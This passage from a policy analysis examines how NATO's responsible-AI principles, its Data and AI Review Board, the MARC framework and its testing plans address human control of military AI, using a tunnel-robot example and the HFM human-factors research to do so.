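| Governability | It has a stop button, and a timer ends the mission after 30 minutes | A way to stop it after the second bend |
| Responsibility and accountability | Written orders name the corporal as responsible | Influence over any shot it fires out of contact |
| Explainability and traceability | It explains each classification and stores the video | The explanations, until the robot comes back |
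| Reliability | It passed its tests for the use case "searching tunnels" | Practice in predicting what it does alone |
| Lawfulness | Lawyers approved the weapon for use against enemy fighters | Any sign that the people ahead may be civilians |
| Bias mitigation | Its developers balanced the training data by ethnicity and gender | A reason to doubt it, after 40 searches without an error |

A defender of the principles could reasonably reply that this is not "appropriate" human-machine interaction, and that sending the robot in without checking for civilians shows poor judgment and too little care. The platoon might also have broken the law, depending on what it could feasibly have found out. But the principles contain no measure for settling what is appropriate, and an official who wanted to approve the robot could defend every entry in the middle column.

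HFM-330's draft requirements help locate the weak point. One of them covers the likely future situation while the system acts without supervision, and the platoon knows almost nothing about what lies beyond the second bend. The dimensions also suggest remedies. The robot could trail a fibre-optic cable, which would restore the corporal's ability to affect it. It could lock its weapon when it loses contact, so that a person still makes the most dangerous choice. Or it could scout first and return with video, giving the platoon time and better information before anyone authorises it to fire.

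But these requirements might not stop the robot, because a careless project team could decide that a ten-year-old map gives a "sufficiently accurate" picture of the tunnel.

### Seventy-five contexts

What counts as sufficient or appropriate depends on the situation, and Meerveld and Lindelauf have tried to organise the possibilities. They wrote their note for a commission on responsible military AI that the Dutch government launched in 2023. They argue that most existing frameworks treat principles such as NATO's as universal, which leaves soldiers and data scientists without clear guidance and leads to inconsistent use.

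Their Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework, which they developed with colleagues, sorts military activity in three ways:

- by domain: land, sea, air, space or cyberspace;
- by type of operation: offensive or defensive, each either kinetic (using physical force) or non-kinetic, plus service and support;
- by level of conflict: peace, the "grey zone" between peace and war, or high-intensity warfare.

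Five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict give 75 contexts, and a principle may need to be interpreted differently in each. One example from the research is a software agent that defends an electricity grid against intruders in the grey zone. People often cannot directly oversee every action in cyber operations, so accountability shifts towards strategic oversight, which means making sure the agent is designed so that its behaviour is predictable, explainable and traceable. The agent must also avoid cutting off civilian services or crossing legal boundaries in a way that escalates the conflict.

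They contrast this with high-intensity combat, where they say ethical and legal standards require full human control over weapons. That requirement is stronger than anything in NATO's principles. It is also hard to reconcile with the HFM research if "full" means that a human approves every shot, because in such combat a ship under missile attack may have to rely on control exercised in advance.

The categories are also too coarse to determine how much control people have. The tunnel robot belongs under land, offensive kinetic operations and high-intensity warfare. So does a tank whose crew reviews each suggested target over a working link, with a minute to decide. Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that real missions cross category boundaries, and suggest combining contexts when they do. Combining contexts would still group the robot with the tank, although they differ in time to decide,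 communications and knowledge of what lies ahead.

Boardman and McNeish list factors that should shape human involvement, including time pressure, the physical and digital environment, and the risks of the system's behaviour. These three can vary within one of the 75 contexts. A project could use MARC to identify the kind of mission and then use the six dimensions to examine control in the particular case.

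Adapting the principles this way makes it harder for allies to apply them consistently. NATO wrote them to give members a coherent approach so that their forces could work together, but if 32 countries each interpreted them for 75 contexts, there could be 2,400 readings. Meerveld and Lindelauf also see inconsistency as a danger, but they attribute it to a lack of practical guidance. On that view, the allies would have to agree on their readings, at least for missions in which they expect to fight together.

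## The review board and the 2024 revised strategy

In October 2022, a year after agreeing the principles, NATO's defence ministers endorsed the creation of a Data and AI Review Board to help put them into practice. Its main task was to write a certification standard. The 2024 revision of the strategy added plans for shared testing. Methods from the HFM research could enter NATO's rules through either the standard or the testing, but there is little sign so far that they have.

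### What the Board does

NATO asks each member country to nominate one person to the Board, from government, academia, the private sector or civil society. The fields it suggests include computer science, engineering, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is not listed, although the social sciences could cover it. When the Board met in February 2023, its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, according to NATO (2023). Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance, also took part.

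The Board has three aims:

- to build trust in NATO's use of AI among the public, innovators, military users and the international community;
- to guide adoption, by turning the principles into standards and practices that people can easily use;
- to give Allies and NATO's own bodies a forum for comparing what works.

The Board has three functions. First, it produces toolkits for responsible AI, including the certification standard. Second, it guides the NATO Enterprise, meaning NATO's own bodies, commands and agencies. People who run AI projects there periodically assess their own work against the principles, and they will have to comply with the standard once the Board issues it. Third, the Board shares the results with member countries, which can choose whether to use the tools.

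The tools are voluntary for countries because governments buy their own weapons and command their own forces, and the 2021 strategy did not change their national obligations. NATO itself owns some surveillance aircraft and a lot of office and headquarters software. In early 2023 it was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis. The Board's requirements therefore apply mostly to these kinds of systems, while a warship's missile defence or an armed robot belongs to a country that can decline to use the requirements.

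Self-assessment has a weakness in that project owners usually want their projects to go ahead, so much depends on how the questions are worded. An owner can easily say yes to "Does the operator have enough time to intervene?" but can't honestly answer "How many seconds did operators need in trials, and how many will they have?" without running a trial. NATO could apply HFM methods with little extra work by using them to improve the questions on the existing form.

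But trials take time, and NATO has told the Board that its work must not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This is a sensible warning against paperwork, though it leaves open which barriers are necessary. A project owner who is behind schedule could easily, and wrongly, treat two weeks of simulator trials as unnecessary.

### A standard due in 2023

The Board started work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected it to be complete by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability, for both companies and public institutions.

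NATO calls the Board's standard a process standard, meaning that it specifies how people should do the work rather than how good the result must be. A factory that manages quality systematically can be certified under ISO 9001, a widely used process standard for quality management, even if its products are mediocre. A certificate based on the Board's standard would likewise show that a team had followed the required steps, such as defining the use case and checking the data, but not that the system identifies 98% of targets correctly or that anyone can stop it in time.

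This is a reasonable choice for an alliance, because a repair scheduler and a missile defence system can share one procedure but not one accuracy figure. It would also suit HFM-330's draft requirements, which leave each project to fill in the numbers. The standard could require teams to fill them in, base them on trials with trained users, and repeat the trials after retraining the model.

There seems to be no public record that the Board finished the standard. In May 2024, five months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from NATO headquarters, still described the Board's task as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits. The slides mention no completed standard, and they list among the main challenges that AI is developing faster than rules and standards. The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and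 technology*, last updated on 30 November 2026, includes the meeting at which work on the standard began, but not its completion. It also includes the launch of a pilot product catalogue, so NATO would probably have listed a finished standard too.

*Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026), a study from the Lithuanian university MRU, provides weaker evidence. It sets out the layers of approval that an AI system needs before use on NATO's networks, and none of them is a certificate for responsible AI. The study is about cybersecurity, so the omission means little by itself. It is more useful as a comparison with information security, where a designated authority must formally certify that a system meets the requirements before anyone deploys it in infrastructure the alliance controls. NATO can therefore make certification compulsory when it considers the risk serious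 enough.

The Board may have circulated drafts or toolkits inside NATO without announcing them. NATO still describes the Board as the focal point for governing responsible AI.

### From principles to products

Two developers at NATO's communications and information agency, Street and Bjelogrlic (2024), have published a method for applying the principles to real products. The method appears in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a book that grew out of a Dutch defence ministry workshop. They draw on their experience of building AI inside the alliance, but the views they give are their own and not NATO's.

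They begin with risk. A development team asks what would happen if the AI were wrong, and how central the application is to the organisation's work. Street and Bjelogrlic list nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, legal breaches, damage to the organisation's reputation and failures that spread into connected systems. The answers place the application in a risk tier, which guides whether each check on a list is required, recommended or unnecessary. A team that skips a required check because it is not feasible or does not apply should record why.

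They contrast a tool that gathers public information for a person to consider with a missile defence tool that triggers a physical response. A colleague's review might be enough for the information-gathering tool. The missile defence tool would probably fall in a high tier, where an independent reviewer is more likely to verify and validate the work.

The checks cover seven areas. The last column of this table suggests what someone trained in HFM methods could add, and is not from the chapter.

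| Area | What the developers check | What an HFM tester could add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Quality, bias and security classification | Whether operators know which conditions are missing from the data |
| Model | Performance, including on subsets of the data | How well the operator and the model perform together |
| Explainability | Why the model produced an output | Whether the user can act on the explanation in the time available |
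| Fairness | Results for different groups of people | Whether operators catch unfair errors or repeat them |
| System integration | Whether the wider system is safe, secure and usable | Whether the operator can stop or redirect it in realistic trials |
| Way of working | Whether the team follows good development practice | Whether future users take part from the design stage |
| Audit | Records of decisions made in developing the model | Records of operators' decisions and the time each one took |

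Some of their readings fill gaps in NATO's wording. For example, they count battle-damage data that comes only from surviving equipment as a form of bias, because it would mislead a model about what destroys a vehicle. They read governability as a developer would, to mean that people manage and monitor a system throughout its life and can roll it back if necessary. Rolling back software usually means restoring an earlier version, which helps on the next mission but doesn't help an officer who must immediately stop a system that has just selected the wrong aircraft.

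Street and Bjelogrlic warn that a team can follow the whole process and still miss problems. They give no results from a product that has been through the checklist, so the chapter shows how the principles could guide development but not how much difference they make.

### What changed in 2024

NATO (2024) released the revised strategy on 10 July, during its Washington summit. The six principles stayed the same. NATO again published only a summary, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

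The most visible addition is generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO calls it vital to use these technologies "as soon as possible" where they apply. It also distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from multi-purpose models, but does not explain how the principles should apply to the latter. The reliability principle is hard to apply to these models because it relies on defined use cases, and a chatbot, unlike a target classifier, can be used for many different tasks.

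According to ITEC's *Artificial Intelligence integration into strategic wargames in NATO HQ SACT* (2025), the headquarters responsible for modernising NATO's forces has explored using large language models in wargames to write scenarios, advise players and advise the adjudicators who decide the outcome of each move. A mistake in a scenario may only make the game less realistic, whereas bad advice to an adjudicator could teach commanders that a poor plan works. If NATO tests "wargaming" as one use case, a single result would hide that difference. Testers would learn more by planting errors in the advice and counting how many the adjudicators catch.

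The revision is also firmer about testing. In 2021 NATO wrote that national test centres "could support" its ambitions for AI. It now wants an alliance-wide TEVV system using centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA's network had 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024. These facilities must be able to determine whether an application is safe and complies with the principles, under varied "technological, procedural and operational conditions". The procedural and operational conditions could include tired operators, poor communications and several alarms at once, which HFM researchers would want to test. NATO also wants a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes, so the kind of work the Board was set up to do in 2022 was still a goal in 2024.

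In the summary, NATO lists accountability in human-machine teams as an issue that deserves attention, alongside energy consumption and a possible shortage of public training data, but proposes no remedy for it.

HFM-322, the Berlin workshop of 2021, had gone further by calling for the certification of human-machine teams. NATO's testing plans refer to AI applications, which are simpler to test because software stays the same until someone changes it, while a team changes whenever someone new joins. Nobody could certify every pairing of person and machine, but armed forces already handle a similar problem with aircraft. They approve the aircraft, qualify the pilot and then check how crews perform together. A certificate for a human-machine team could similarly specify the training operators need and the conditions in which the combination was tested, and it could lapse when engineers retrain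 the model.

The HFM Panel has also taken up generative AI. In March 2025 it met with the Information Systems Technology Panel at Wachtberg, near Bonn, to discuss it (meeting IST-HFM-225). Messier 42, a company that took part, recalls in *Rethinking Trust* (2025) that it presented secure frameworks for deploying the technology, and argues that leaders must know when, where and how to apply their tools. Its account does not establish what the panels concluded. Generative AI matters for human control because a model can give different answers to the same question, which makes it hard for its operator to predict. Belgium's Royal Military Academy lists a follow-up, *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting on "Military Applications of Generative AI 2026"*, which was meant to share the state of the art and start further research. Researchers were still organising their work on the technology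 nearly two years after NATO had urged its rapid use.

### Public trust and operators' trust

The Board's first aim is to build trust, and it lists the public first among those whose trust it seeks. NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan, which ministers endorsed in the same month as the Board, has a similar goal. In the plan's summary, NATO says it wants the public to trust it to use autonomous systems responsibly, and warns that adversaries may try to spread distrust. Building public trust is a legitimate aim because democracies need public consent for their defence policies.

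An operator, however, needs calibrated trust, which sometimes means trusting a system less. The warship system in the earlier example makes more mistakes near a civilian air route than over open sea, but a certificate would look the same in both places. If the certificate reassured the officer equally in both, it would do harm near the air route.

Street and Bjelogrlic write that the more explainable an AI's behaviour is, the more people will trust it. That is often true, but a good explanation should reduce trust when it shows that the system has mistaken an airliner for a missile. In the autonomy plan, NATO seeks "appropriate levels of trust", which is closer to the HFM idea. The plan divides trust into trust in technology, operational trust and public trust, but the summary does not define any of them or cover what to do when they conflict.

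Operators need to know exactly where a system fails, but publishing those details would help an enemy exploit them. Citizens can do without the failure rates if they have other ways to judge the institution, such as how many projects failed a review and what happened after an accident. NATO could publish this information without describing any system's weaknesses. At present, outsiders cannot find out whether the certification standard exists.

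### Evidence of influence

Neither the HFM Panel nor "meaningful human control" appears in the published summaries of the 2021 strategy, the Board's founding, the autonomy plan or the 2024 revision. When NATO discusses joint research in the 2024 summary, it names the Science for Peace and Security programme, which funds work with partner countries, but does not mention the STO. These omissions are only moderate evidence against influence, because governments rarely credit their sources in short public summaries and might do so in the full strategies.

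The principles more likely came from the US Defense Department, which adopted five AI ethics principles in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). NATO's list has a close counterpart for each, and according to Breaking Defense it strongly reflects them. For autonomous weapons, NATO's plan relies on guiding principles that governments endorsed in UN talks in 2019. These call for human responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle, an idea that is also central to HFM-330's work. Similarities between NATO policy and HFM research may therefore mean only that both drew on the same debates.

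People from the two sides have met. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* has chapters by Jurriaan van Diggelen and Kate Devitt, both members of HFM-330, as well as by Street and Bjelogrlic, and the contributors spent two days discussing each other's work. This was a good opportunity for HFM methods to reach NATO's developers informally. Yet Street and Bjelogrlic cite no HFM publication. They mainly cite international standards bodies, governments and companies, and they thank Microsoft and the software company Solita for their help.

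Later contacts show interest in human-autonomy teaming across the alliance, but they are just as inconclusive. IDEaS (2025) lists a Brussels symposium in September 2025 at which the same US naval officer was due to give an update on NATO's Autonomy Task Force and present a NATO survey on human-autonomy teaming. That November, two NATO-affiliated centres and Sweden's defence research agency presented their own study of the subject, *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* (NATO C2COE, 2025). Nordic Defence Sector reported that NATO publicised HFM-330's final report with a press release in January 2026.

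The influence of NATO's principles on HFM research is easier to document than the reverse, since HFM-330's final report has a section on the principles. No public document shows a NATO rule, template or test that adopts an HFM method, though the Board's internal papers could include one. Publishing the assessment templates would largely settle the question.

### Faster adoption in 2025 and 2026

At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, Allied leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan. Its goal is to bring new technological products into the armed forces within 24 months, and it calls for countries to accept more risk in doing so. By comparison, the Board's work on a certification standard has produced no public result in almost four years.

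The plan also provides for NATO standards of approval, and new test sites are opening. A range in Latvia ran its first TEVV campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. Testers in such campaigns could use HFM methods to measure the operators while they test the drones.

In July 2026 NATO launched a drone programme that aims, among other things, to increase the number of drone operators in Allied forces fivefold by the end of 2027, according to NATO. If it succeeds, at least four in five operators will have less than 18 months' experience. Not all of their drones will use AI, but the new operators whose drones do will have had little time to learn where the AI tends to fail. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) argues that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation, rather than new kinds of vulnerability. If so, training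 these operators matters as much as testing their equipment.

The 2024 revision also gives the NATO Innovation Fund, the alliance's €1 billion venture capital fund, a role in encouraging companies to follow the principles. The fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) makes responsible development and deployment a key consideration when it chooses investments. However, the fund backs start-ups, and most of the alliance's weapons come from large manufacturers, many of them American.

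This dependence has become harder to reconcile with the principles. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the United States has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy in order to compete with China. It cites a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI, and a new Pentagon strategy that puts speed first. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. ICDS urges Europe to deploy military AI faster, and to do so safely and coherently.

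The Board cannot make the United States follow the principles, because its tools are voluntary for every member. A European buyer can still write conditions into a contract. For a missile defence system, it could require the manufacturer to show how many seconds operators needed in trials, and refuse delivery if the system gives them less time.
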